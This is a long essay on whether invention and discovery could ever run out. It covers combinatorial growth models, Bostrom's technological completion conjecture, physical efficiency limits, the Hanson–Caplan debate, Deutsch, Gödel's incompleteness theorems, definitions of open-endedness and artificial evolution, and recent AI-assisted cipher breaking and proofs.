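Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, looked for conditions that would prevent growth from reaching infinity. If any two inventions can combine, the number of new ones is proportional to the number of pairs, which gives the φ = 2 equation from the population forecasts. Fitted to US patents from 1980 to 2010, the equation reaches infinity in 2027. They warned that the result depends on which years are used, and that patents had grown exponentially or more slowly in earlier periods. The curve soon overshot the actual count, since it starts from just under 8 million patents in 2010 and passes 13 million in 2018, when the Patent Office issued number 10 million.

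They then assume that inventions contribute less to new ones as they age. If usefulness fades exponentially, the infinity disappears. Suppose, for simplicity, that inventors can build only on the latest 1,000 inventions. These form about 500,000 pairs, however many older inventions there are. If 1 pair in 10,000 produces something each year, people will make 50 inventions a year for ever. The total grows linearly, so its percentage growth falls towards zero, though the supply never runs out.

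Growth can still run to infinity if inventions lose their usefulness slowly enough. When inventions are made from pairs, this happens if usefulness declines more slowly than with the square root of age, the rate at which an invention 100 times as old is a tenth as useful. Jones cites a finding by Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues that more than 80 per cent of the technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. That makes a sharp cut-off unlikely, although it doesn't show how often inventors use the oldest technologies.

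In their model, Solé and colleagues measure an invention's age by the number of inventions that have come after it, rather than in years. This is why ageing could prevent an explosion in their model but not in that of Steel and colleagues, who removed items at a constant rate over time. If inventions stay useful for 20 years and more arrive each year than the last, the useful stock keeps growing and an explosion is still possible. But if each invention stays useful only until the next 1,000 have appeared, the useful stock can never exceed 1,000.

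Some inventions become obsolete as later ones accumulate, the way cars displaced carriages. Skills that people stop practising, however, are lost after a number of years, whatever anyone else invents. Obsolescence therefore prevents explosive growth only if new inventions push out old ones at least roughly one for one.

Bellina and colleagues object to these infinities on different grounds, pointing out that an equation reaches infinity at a fixed date only if time is continuous. If invention happens in rounds, the number of inventions is finite after any number of rounds. In the earlier φ = 2 example, knowledge starts at 1 and becomes infinite after 50 years. If people instead add to their knowledge once a year, using only what they had at the start of that year, it reaches about 18 after 50 years but about 2 × 10³⁶ after 60.

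The rounds matter more than counting inventions in whole numbers. Steel and colleagues also use whole numbers, but their process still explodes because the waits between inventions can shrink towards zero. A minimum time for building and testing each generation of inventions would keep the waits from shrinking that far, but by itself it would delay the explosion by only a few years. Weitzman's limit is likely to matter more, because people would run out of money and time to test new inventions long before they had 10³⁶ of them.

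## What would it mean to run out of things to invent?

"Running out of things to invent" has at least five meanings, and in at least one of them people could run out and still go on inventing forever. For each meaning, the table gives an example from one area of technology where it has already come true, or nearly so.

| What runs out | A case | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental laws still to discover | Physicists have known the laws behind ordinary chemistry since the 1920s | New drugs, plastics and batteries |
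| Important capabilities still to attain | A message can reach the far side of the Earth in a fraction of a second, and light itself needs 67 milliseconds | Cheaper and more reliable ways to send it |
| Room to make devices more efficient | The best large electric motors waste about 1 per cent of their electricity | Lighter and cheaper motors |
| Finds that repay their cost | A company that developed a new antibiotic went bankrupt within a year of its approval | Research that governments or charities pay for |
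| Finds much better than what people already have | Readers can choose from many thousands of typefaces | New typefaces |

People can keep inventing things long after they discover the scientific laws behind them. In 1929 Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote that physicists knew the laws underlying the whole of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was solving the equations. Nylon, lithium-ion batteries and most of the drugs in a modern pharmacy came later. People can also invent things before they know the relevant laws. They built steam engines before anyone had worked out thermodynamics.

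Whether a discovery earns back its cost depends on who pays for it and who benefits. The antibiotic in the table is plazomicin. The American company Achaogen won approval for it in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve for infections that resist older ones, so a valuable drug may sell very few doses. This way of running out is the easiest to reverse, since cheaper research or a new source of money can make the same search worthwhile again.

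### Attaining every important capability

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology is one that physical laws and the available materials allow.

The conjecture is not true by definition, and he describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might be possible but so difficult to develop that people would never reach it, however long they tried. One example might be a design with no workable intermediate steps, which evolution could not produce either. Or a capability might depend on one technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues in other fields. For example, if every country banned human cloning forever, people might never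 be able to have a child genetically identical to themselves.

He finds the idea plausible mainly because progress in one field makes other fields easier. Funders can speed up the capabilities they favour, but neglected ones should still arrive eventually, either by an indirect route or because general advances have made the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort. For example, sequencing the first human genome took an international project more than a decade and about $3 billion. Laboratories now sequence a genome for a few hundred dollars, so a small team can look for the cause of a rare disease that nobody would have paid to investigate in 1990. The argument is weaker for a capability that has little in common with anything people are already working on.

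EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* leaves out the words "important" and "basic" and extends the claim to every technological capability that physics allows, which is almost certainly false. Chemists often put the number of possible drug-like molecules at around 10⁶⁰, about a thousand times the number of atoms in the Sun. If each molecule needed its own method of manufacture, nobody could ever develop them all. But a machine that built any such molecule to order would be a single basic capability, and people might well attain it. So how close people are to completion depends partly on how finely they divide up capabilities.

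We can sometimes tell that a capability is possible long before anyone has it. Bostrom recommends a method that the engineer Eric Drexler called "theoretical applied science", which uses simulations and established physics to study systems nobody can yet build. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did something similar in 1903, when he calculated how much fuel a rocket needs to reach a given speed. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years later. The method can add to the list of attainable capabilities, but it can't show that the list is complete, because there may be others nobody has thought of.

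If the conjecture is true and research never stops, people will eventually obtain each important capability that physics allows. This guarantees technological maturity, the state in which people have nearly all of those capabilities, only if the list of important basic capabilities is finite and civilisation keeps what it has learned or can easily recover it. If the list were infinite, each capability could arrive on some date without there ever being a date by which most of them had arrived. People can also lose capabilities. Until 2003 a passenger could fly from London to New York in about three and a half hours, but no airline has offered a flight that fast since Concorde retired.

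Bostrom allows that someone could accept the conjecture and still expect research to stop before it is complete. If population stopped growing in Kortum's model, this would happen and technological maturity would never come. Even at maturity, engineers could still produce new designs for doing the same things.

### How close machines are to their limits

Efficiency is the easiest of the five meanings to measure, because physics often sets the limit. The engineering company ABB has built a 44-megawatt electric motor that turns 99.05 per cent of its electricity into motion. No invention could cut the electricity needed for the same work by more than 0.95 per cent. Small motors have more room for improvement, and those in household appliances often waste a third or more of their electricity.

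Computers are much further from their limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In late 2025 the most efficient supercomputer on the Green500, a ranking by energy use, did about 73 billion calculations per joule. Each calculation therefore took about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, nearly five billion times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

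That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a single calculation on 64-bit numbers erases many bits. If it erases 10,000, the computer uses about 480,000 times the minimum energy, so efficiency could double almost 19 more times. At one doubling every three years, roughly the pace of the past decade, computers would reach the limit in about 57 years. Engineers may get stuck much sooner if they keep using silicon transistors.

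Computers may also be able to avoid Landauer's limit. It applies only to erasing information, and in 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation without erasing anything. Nobody has built a practical computer that works this way. A motor can't avoid its limit, because giving out more energy than it took in would break the law of conservation of energy. So before treating a limit as final, we need to know whether it applies to the task itself or only to the usual way of doing it.

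Even a final limit on efficiency leaves plenty to invent. Large electric motors were already more than 90 per cent efficient about a century ago. Since then engineers have added stronger magnets and electronic speed control, and have made motors small and light enough for drones. Each of these changes was useful in ways that efficiency does not measure.

### Caplan's question about art

In a 2010 Econlib post, Caplan reported that Hanson had repeatedly told him people would discover all useful science and technology within the next million years. Caplan asked whether Hanson would say the same of art. If there is only so much to know, perhaps there is also only so much interesting art to create.

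Caplan expected the reply that science is about truth, which is finite, while art is about creativity, which isn't. He thought this would not help Hanson, because "useful" may have more in common with "interesting" than with "true". Even if science stopped advancing, people might keep finding new applications for it forever. He added that scientific questions, as distinct from answers, seem as open-ended as artistic visions.

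Hanson replied that he had never expected discovery to end. He agreed that there are far too many possible combinations to exhaust, and that our descendants will find new stories, art and theorems. He claimed that economic growth from innovation will almost stop within a million years, measured by the value it gives to "creatures like us". By then each new find will have "very close value substitutes in billions of previous discoveries". Someone may enjoy being the first to find a new theorem, but people will gain no more from it than their ancestors gained from the last million theorems.

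The reply assumes that the value creatures like us can obtain has an upper bound. This is plausible, since human brains and lives are finite. We may be far from that bound, but over a million years the distance hardly matters, for the same reason as in the atoms calculation. Growth of only 0.01 per cent a year would make life about 3 × 10⁴³ times better by then. Unless human life can improve by that much, average growth over the period has to be even slower.

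For many goods, Hanson's argument doesn't need a bound. Someone who reads a novel a week for 80 years finishes about 4,200 novels. Suppose a library holds a billion novels, this reader can find the best 4,200, and quality has the exponential tail described earlier, with an average of 1. The chosen novels will have an average quality of 13.4. If writers add another billion novels, the average rises to 14.1, so doubling the stock of literature improves this person's reading by about 5 per cent. The next doubling improves it by a slightly smaller percentage. Quality has no ceiling in this example, but new novels still become close substitutes for old ones because the reader has so little time.

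With the Pareto tail, each doubling of the library would improve the reader's selection by 41 per cent, however large the library already was. Growth would therefore stop only when the books reached the limit of what people can appreciate, and nobody knows how high that limit is.

Close substitutes are harder to find when the world keeps changing. Each year's influenza vaccine has to match the strains in circulation, and vaccines against earlier strains may be no help, however many there are. Few eighteenth-century satires can substitute for one about this year's politicians. Inventing new things of this kind could remain valuable for ever, which counts against a literal reading of Hanson's claim about substitutes. But these inventions mostly replace value lost as the world changes. A population that gets a new, equally effective vaccine each year needs constant invention but becomes no healthier,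 so this doesn't undermine his claim about growth.

Hanson's answer also only partly addresses Caplan's point about questions. A new question can open a field where nobody has found anything yet, and the first discoveries there may be unlike anything people already have. Patients before the 1840s had opium and alcohol, but neither was a close substitute for the first surgical anaesthetics. To keep his conclusion, Hanson has to assume that discoveries in new fields will eventually serve only needs that older discoveries already meet well. That assumption is reasonable if human needs stay fixed, but much less so if people change themselves.

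Hanson accepts that someone might create beings who gain ever more value from ever rarer finds, but he says that we aren't such beings and don't have unlimited sympathy for them, and he doubts that competition would produce them. In his view, people evolved to prize rare creations because making or finding them showed ability, so if ability has a limit, the value of displaying it should too. This is the weakest part of his case, because people enjoy food and music for many reasons besides showing off, and anyone who deliberately designed a new kind of mind could ignore what evolution would favour.

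### Earlier announcements of the end

People have announced the end of science or invention before, and those who doubt that there is any limit often quote these announcements. In a well-known example from 1894, the physicist Albert Michelson said at the opening of a laboratory at the University of Chicago that physicists had probably established most of the great underlying principles, and that what remained was mainly to apply them rigorously and measure more precisely. Physicists discovered X-rays the next year and the electron in 1897, and quantum theory and relativity soon followed.

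Michelson was talking about fundamental laws, not inventions, and he added that physics might still hold surprises. He was still mistaken, and he had already seen some of the evidence against his view. In 1887 he and Edward Morley had tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance then thought to carry light, and had found nothing. Relativity later explained that result.

The most quoted announcement of all is probably fictional. Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office in 1899, supposedly declared that everything that could be invented had been invented. Nobody has found the remark in his writings, and a joke in almost the same words appeared that year in the British humour magazine *Punch*. Duell's annual report described a growing number of patents, and in 1902 he predicted that the new century's inventions would make all earlier ones look insignificant. The supposed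 remark is the broadest claim of the group because it covers useful inventions in general, but it isn't evidence about how well experts forecast, since no expert seems to have made it.

Stent's main worry was that comfortable people would stop striving, but he also thought that molecular biologists had answered most of the great questions in their field. By the late 1960s they had worked out the structure of DNA and how cells read it. He was partly right about basic principles, since the structure of DNA only had to be discovered once, but his forecast would have badly misled an inventor. In the 1970s biologists learned to cut, join and sequence DNA, and an industry grew out of those techniques.

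In *The End of Science* (1996), the journalist John Horgan argued that scientists were unlikely to make more discoveries as fundamental as evolution, relativity or quantum mechanics. He excluded applied science, so new vaccines and better computers don't contradict his claim. The discoveries of the Higgs boson and gravitational waves, two of the most celebrated since then, confirmed existing theories. The 1998 discovery that the expansion of the universe is speeding up was a surprise, and it may lead to new laws. On balance, Horgan's claim has held up much better than Michelson's.

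Together, these cases are weak evidence against a limit. If discovery ends only once, every announcement before then will be wrong, so we would expect a string of failures whether or not an end is coming. People also remember the failures because they are funny, and rarely mention the geographers who correctly said that there were no more continents to find. The failures do give us reason to distrust the feeling that discovery is nearly finished. Michelson saw no large gaps in physics, but a missing law doesn't leave a gap that physicists can see.

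Chemists once had a better way to tell when a search was finished. After Henry Moseley's X-ray measurements of 1913, they could give every element a whole number and see which numbers were missing between hydrogen and uranium. They had filled all seven gaps by 1945, and they could be confident that this search was over because they knew how many elements the list should contain.

### Lists that empty and lists that refill

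An online list of unsolved historical ciphers shrank quickly in autumn 2026. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps the list, and people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers since mid-September, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, and needed to learn very little about codebreaking. The model broke the cipher in six hours, revealing the positions of French and allied troops.

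AI is unusually well suited to solving ciphers because, as the historian Breen (2026) explains in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, experts have already identified the problems, the data are online, and, above all, anyone can check whether a proposed solution is right. These conditions help AI quickly solve problems that people have already identified, but they don't help it decide which new problems to work on.

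Tomokiyo told AFP that some tough problems might last for years because there is less relevant data to work with. Some may never be solved. If a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, an English message must be about 28 letters long to have only one sensible reading. A shorter message may have several, and no amount of intelligence can show which one the writer meant. Other puzzles turn out to have nothing to solve. When Breen asked GPT-6 Astra about a supposedly coded book belonging to the Elizabethan occultist John Dee, its answer was that the text was almost entirely nonsense syllables.

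The list is still growing. In October 2025, Tomokiyo reported on his blog, Cryptiana, that he had added an undeciphered 1657 letter from the French minister Le Tellier to a general in Flanders. Archives must hold many more that nobody has noticed. But the supply is fixed, though its size is unknown, because people in 1657 wrote only so many letters and solving one doesn't create another.

Mathematics works differently, because answers lead to new questions. In 1874 Georg Cantor proved that there are more points on a line than whole numbers, although both are infinite. Four years later he asked whether any infinite collection of points has a size in between. That question made sense only once he had shown that infinite collections can differ in size.

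Hilbert's *Mathematical Problems* told mathematicians in 1900 that a branch of science is alive as long as it offers "an abundance of problems", and that a lack of them foreshadows its extinction. By that test, mathematics was still alive in 2026, although problems were being solved faster than ever. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveyed papers that made substantial use of AI and counted 717 named open problems in them. Mathematicians had posed 36 of those problems, about 5 per cent, in 2026 itself. The survey appeared in August, so new problems were arriving and attracting work within months. It doesn't show whether they were arriving as fast as old ones were being solved, because it covers only problems that someone had tried to solve with AI.

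The current fear of an "end of mathematics" is about people no longer being needed, rather than about running out of problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the grief and anger that followed OpenAI's announcement on 8 September that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in the field. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. A codebreaker told Tomokiyo much the same about ciphers: "I feel useless." Unlike Aaronson, the codebreakers were also running out of puzzles. Good, too, was describing the end of a human role when he wrote of the last invention that people need make.

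The two complaints may be connected. In the 1990s Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by proving part of a larger conjecture. Other mathematicians understood his proof, which let them extend his method to the rest of the conjecture by 2001. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) warns that an AI tool may produce a long, computer-verified proof that nobody understands, including the people who asked for it. Such a proof removes a problem from the list of open ones and may add none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin's related worry that rapid solutions could bypass the failed attempts and tool-building through which fields develop.

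AI might also take over posing the questions. *Calabi-Yau at 50* sees no reason why it couldn't create new conjectures and fields, since solving open problems already takes creativity. Anyone can produce a question, such as what the trillionth digit of some number is, but it is hard to choose the ones worth answering, as it is with Romer's recipes. *From Solvers to Research* notes that the mathematician Maryna Viazovska sees the value of mathematics in posing meaningful questions and understanding the answers.

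An unlimited supply of meaningful questions would not settle the dispute between Caplan and Hanson. Hanson included theorems among the things our descendants will keep finding. Mathematicians could always pose and answer new problems, and each answer could still be worth about as much to them as the one before.

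## Could discovery go on for ever?

Hanson expects our descendants to keep finding new theorems and stories that are worth hardly more to them than the old ones. The physicist David Deutsch is far more hopeful, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can keep solving problems that matter for as long as they look for better explanations. He opens the book by asking whether progress must end in catastrophe or "some sort of completion", or is unbounded (quoted in The Marginalian, 2011), and he answers that it is unbounded.

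### Every solution brings a problem

Deutsch thinks all progress comes from good explanations, which are hard to change without spoiling them. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, but a story about another god would have explained it just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation because a different tilt would give different seasons.

Even good explanations contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. When two theories contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, which gives people a problem to solve. Deutsch considers problems inevitable "because our knowledge will always be infinitely far from complete". Solutions also cause new problems. Antibiotics cure infections, for example, but resistant bacteria survive and multiply, so doctors need new drugs.

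He also holds that problems are soluble, because someone with the right knowledge could bring about any physical change that the laws of nature allow. He reasons that if a change stayed impossible however much people knew, that would be a regularity of nature, and some law would have to explain it. He does not promise that people will find the knowledge in time, and he thinks societies that suppress criticism can stop progressing altogether.

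The weak point is the claim that knowledge will always be infinitely far from complete. People may correct their last important mistake about a subject without ever being certain that they have. Chemists could in principle be wrong about the elements between hydrogen and uranium, yet there are almost certainly none left to find. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch told Horgan that he does not believe in a final theory of physics, but he offered only a guess that deeper theories will always reveal deeper problems. Physicists could therefore still run out of fundamental laws to discover.

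His claim that problems are soluble implies, awkwardly, that people who never stop trying can eventually reach technological maturity if the list of important capabilities is finite. Bostrom's conjecture has the same implication.

Deutsch could reply that the list is never finished because people keep thinking of new things to want. He recalls a colleague who dismissed colour television after spending five minutes considering how well it would do the job of a black-and-white set. Meanwhile, other people were finding new uses for colour screens. Hanson risks the same mistake in his argument about close substitutes, because whether one thing can replace another depends on what people want to do with it. But we can't infer from past surprises of this kind that there will always be more.

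Deutsch describes the growth of knowledge as a move from problems to better problems. This could even support Hanson, because one problem can be better than another if it causes less suffering. A parent choosing between two good schools has a better problem than a parent whose child has smallpox, but has less to gain from solving it.

### As long as somebody wants something

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, gives an economic version of the argument in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*. He expects there to be things to invent as long as anyone suffers, dies, puts up with an inconvenience or worries about the price of groceries. The economist Robert Gordon had written that the great innovations of 1870 to 1970, such as electricity and cars, could happen only once, and Crawford replied that this is true of every invention.

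Gordon's point is stronger than that reply suggests, because some gains are too large to repeat. In 1900 more than one in ten American babies died before their first birthday. Now about one in 180 does, so no future invention can save nearly as large a share of babies. Crawford can fairly answer that people still grow old and die, and that nobody has yet invented a way to prevent it.

People can have needs that no invention could meet. Someone on Earth may want to talk to a friend on Mars without a delay, but nothing travels faster than light, and light takes at least three minutes each way.

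Crawford compares fields of invention to mines. One field may run out, but people open others, as they did with computing in the twentieth century and mRNA technology in the twenty-first. He points out that progress has sped up since the Stone Age even though ideas kept getting harder to find. He is less sure that the pace will last if population stops growing.

Crawford's argument is a good answer to anyone who sees one field run out of discoveries and concludes that people have already made all the great improvements, but it tells us little about the distant future. The number of fields may be limited, just as the number of mines on Earth is, and Crawford's evidence that new fields will keep opening is that they have done so until now.

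### Why no list of axioms is enough

Mathematicians have proved that one kind of discovery can never be complete. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two incompleteness theorems about formal systems. A formal system consists of a language, some axioms (statements accepted without proof) and rules for deriving further statements, all precise enough for a computer to check whether a proof is valid. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

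According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the first theorem is that any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within the system.

1. Give every symbol a number, and combine these numbers so that each statement and each proof has its own code number.
2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so whether one number is the code of a proof of a given statement is a question of arithmetic. The system can settle it by calculation.
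3. Construct a statement, G, that the system itself can show to be true exactly when no number is the code of a proof of G.
4. Suppose that the system proves G. That proof has a code number, and the system can verify by calculation that it is the code of a proof of G. It can then prove that G is false as well, which is impossible if the system is consistent. So the system cannot prove G.
5. No number is therefore the code of a proof of G, which is exactly the condition for G to be true.

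The system cannot disprove G either, provided it never wrongly proves that a number with some property it can check exists. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser constructed a slightly different statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove as long as it is consistent.

Mathematicians could add G as an axiom, and then it would have a one-line proof. But the enlarged system still meets the conditions of the theorem, so it has a new unprovable statement. They could repeat this a million times, or add an infinite list of axioms that a computer can recognise, and the system would still be incomplete. The theorem therefore shows that no fixed set of axioms is enough to prove all the truths of arithmetic, but it does not identify any truth that people can never prove.

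### Endless truths and useful ones

Feferman (2006), in *The impact of the incompleteness theorems on mathematics*, distinguished this inexhaustibility from a simpler kind. Even with one fixed set of axioms, there are infinitely many statements to prove, and at any moment people have proved only finitely many. He thought the simpler kind mattered more to working mathematicians, who usually make progress by using accepted principles ingeniously.

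Elementary Euclidean geometry has the second kind of inexhaustibility without the first. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that its axioms settle every question in the subject, and that a mechanical method can find each answer. There are still infinitely many theorems. But it is easy to generate infinitely many truths, such as 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on.

Gödel doubted that most mathematicians would need his new axioms. In 1951 he described an endless hierarchy of axioms about sets, and estimated that the first three levels contained 99.9 per cent of the mathematics of the day. Feferman conjectured that all the mathematics scientists use fits into a system no stronger than Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. He had checked much of it. If he was right, engineers could go on for ever without any of the new axioms that Gödel's theorem requires.

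Some natural questions do need new axioms. The best-known is Cantor's question of whether there is a size of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the points on a line. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle it. But in 2006 Feferman knew of no unsolved problem about whole numbers that had already interested mathematicians before someone showed that Peano arithmetic could not settle it.

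One of the problems he discussed was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code by the next day, and several independent programs had confirmed the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the problem had stayed open for 167 years because mathematicians lacked ideas, not because they needed new axioms.

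The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that Gödel's theorem makes physics inexhaustible too, since the laws of physics include rules for doing mathematics. Feferman replied in a 2006 lecture, *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, that a system containing both physics and arithmetic would leave some statements about numbers unsettled, but its physical laws could still be complete. People might know every law governing particles and forces while mathematicians continued to add axioms about numbers. Gödel's theorem therefore implies that mathematicians could not finish their subject, but it does not rule out running out of inventions in any of the five senses.

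### What a finite memory can hold

A civilisation also needs memory to store its discoveries. If each line of Alpöge's proof averages 50 characters, the proof takes up about seven billion bits. The Milky Way's 10¹⁰⁶ bits would hold some 10⁹⁶ proofs of that length. After that, the civilisation would have to erase something before it could record anything new. Even then, it could never write down a theorem too long to fit in its memory, so it could only ever record finitely many theorems.

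People can make room by compressing what they know. A table of every product of two six-digit numbers would have about 800 billion entries, but the method children learn for multiplying them fits on a page. Similarly, a civilisation could store a set of axioms and have a computer derive the theorems again as needed. This saves memory but takes more time, and finding a particular theorem could take longer than the stars will last.

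Forgetting can also make new discoveries harder to understand. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who reads ever more advanced Wikipedia articles until their memory is full. There are still new articles to read, but the reader can no longer build on the ones they have forgotten. For example, a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule, a method for finding derivatives.

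### Surprising, but possible to learn

Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, use this idea to define open-endedness. A system produces a series of things, such as inventions, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the average error when the observer uses everything seen up to time t to predict what the system will produce at a later time T. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

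- Novelty: for every t and T, there is a later time T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: if t′ is between t and T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

In other words, someone who stopped learning today would find new things more and more surprising, while someone who kept learning would get better at predicting them. The table applies the definition to examples from the paper.

| What the system produces | Observer | Novel? | Learnable? |
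|---|---|---|---|
| Random television static | Anyone | No, once the observer knows the pattern of randomness | Yes, until then |
| Static that keeps switching to a new random pattern | Anyone | Yes | No |
| Aircraft designs | A mouse | Yes | No |
| Aircraft designs | A student of aerospace engineering | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft designs | An alien who knows far more about aircraft | No | Yes |

Only the student sees an open-ended system. The aircraft designs are the same in all three cases, so whether invention is open-ended depends on who is observing it.

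The answer also depends on what the observer tries to predict. Platt's airliners look far less novel to someone who tracks only their speed than to someone who studies their materials.

Alpöge's proof is novel to mathematicians, but they have not yet learned much from it. A few days after its release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). If AI systems made discoveries that people could never understand, discovery might be open-ended for the machines but not for us. Hughes and colleagues point out that a superhuman AI with a larger memory could find its own work open-ended for longer than people would. Deutsch denies that people could ever be in the mouse's position. He thinks humans are already universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything any mind could, so he rejects Vinge's claim that superhuman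 minds will end the human era. Extra memory and speed would still matter in practice, as the Wikipedia reader found.

The definition does not require the surprises to be useful, or to grow by much. Suppose the average error is 1 − 1/2ⁿ for a forecast n years ahead. It is 0.5 after one year, 0.75 after two and 0.999 after ten. Both conditions hold for ever, though the error never reaches 1 and barely rises after the first decade. A stream of new typefaces could behave like this. A process can therefore be open-ended and still produce only close substitutes, which is what Hanson expects.

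A real process may also be open-ended only for a time. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, who improved by studying them. But Go has a finite number of positions, so there is a perfect strategy that nobody can improve on. Another DeepMind system, AdA, learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because the range of tasks and the size of its neural network were limited.

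Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, require only that, at any point, something new to the observer will eventually appear. Even this weaker condition requires infinitely many distinct products, more than any finite region can hold. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) keeps the test of novelty and learnability but places many current AI systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents. Treating open-endedness as a matter of degree also suits human invention better, since nobody can observe it for ever.

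### Evolution inside a computer

Biologists and computer scientists have tried to build open-ended systems since the early 1990s, when the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra. In Tierra, short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory and processing time. Some programs soon evolved into parasites that used other programs' instructions to reproduce. But *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports that Tierra and a similar system, Avida, produced a rich variety of organisms at first and eventually petered out.

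Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised a way to measure whether a system keeps producing new adaptations. Each component of the system, such as a species or a type of program, gains a point for every period it survives. Researchers compare the scores with those from a version in which survival is random. A component that lasts much longer than it would by chance counts as a successful adaptation. An open-ended system keeps producing these. According to *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, Bedau and colleagues used this measure in 1997 and found that artificial systems evolved very differently from life on Earth, which never seemed to stagnate. Later tests of Tierra and of Echo, a simulated ecosystem, gave similar results.

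Other researchers measure diversity, complexity or how far a computer can compress a record of the system. Each measure can mislead. Random static is the hardest thing to compress, but it isn't inventive. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) noted that some algorithms keep producing novelty without any apparent pressure to adapt. Novelty alone is therefore fairly easy to produce. The review also concluded that no artificial system was as open-ended as biological evolution, and that researchers did not understand the mechanisms well enough to build one that was.

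Recent work has not overturned that conclusion. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most artificial evolutionary systems still reach a plateau in complexity. The study used an AI to search many simulated worlds for varied ecosystems. The search supplies some of the variety, so diverse results need not mean that any one world keeps producing new things. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) finds that researchers do not fully agree on a definition of open-ended evolution, and adds that classifying a system as open-ended does not explain how it became so.

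*TerraLingua* (2026) studies groups of AI agents, built on language models, that interact without preset objectives. It points out that most definitions require researchers to decide beforehand what to count, though the most important novelty may be of a kind nobody anticipated. For example, a biologist cataloguing single cells two billion years ago might have ignored a few that had started to stick together, and so missed the beginnings of multicellular life.

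Language models also make it harder to say where novelty comes from, because they have learned from so much human writing. Deutsch had raised a similar doubt about artificial evolution. He suggested that the programmer might have created all the knowledge while writing the program, and that running it added none.

The plateaus show that variation and selection are not enough to keep producing useful novelty. They are weak evidence that human invention will level off, because these worlds are tiny compared with the real one. The random Boolean networks paper calls biological evolution "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales, because the number of possible organisms is vast and evolution is far from settling down.

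Much of life's novelty, however, has consisted of new designs for old capabilities. Insects were flying more than 300 million years ago, and pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved flight later, with quite different wings. But human language, which has no close substitute in any other animal, appeared only within the last few million years. The repeated evolution of flight did not mean that life had run out of new capabilities.

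## Would faster AI research bring the limits closer?

If technology has a limit, anything that speeds up research makes people reach it sooner. AI could therefore speed up invention at first, and invention could still run out a few decades later.

Suppose that technology follows a logistic curve and starts at a millionth of its ceiling. If it starts at X₀, has a ceiling of K and grows at first by a rate r, it gets halfway to the ceiling after

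t = ln(K/X₀ − 1) / r

years. The climb from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes (2 ln 9)/r years, or about 4.4/r.

| | Initial growth of 3% a year | Initial growth of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years to get halfway | 460 | 46 |
| Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | 146 | 15 |
| Years from 90% to 99% | 80 | 8 |
| Fastest gain in one year, as a share of the ceiling | 0.75% | 7.5% |

The faster society has a much more dramatic peak, but it also slows down ten times sooner. Raising the ceiling a millionfold would delay the midpoint by 460 years at the slower rate, but by only 46 years at the faster one.

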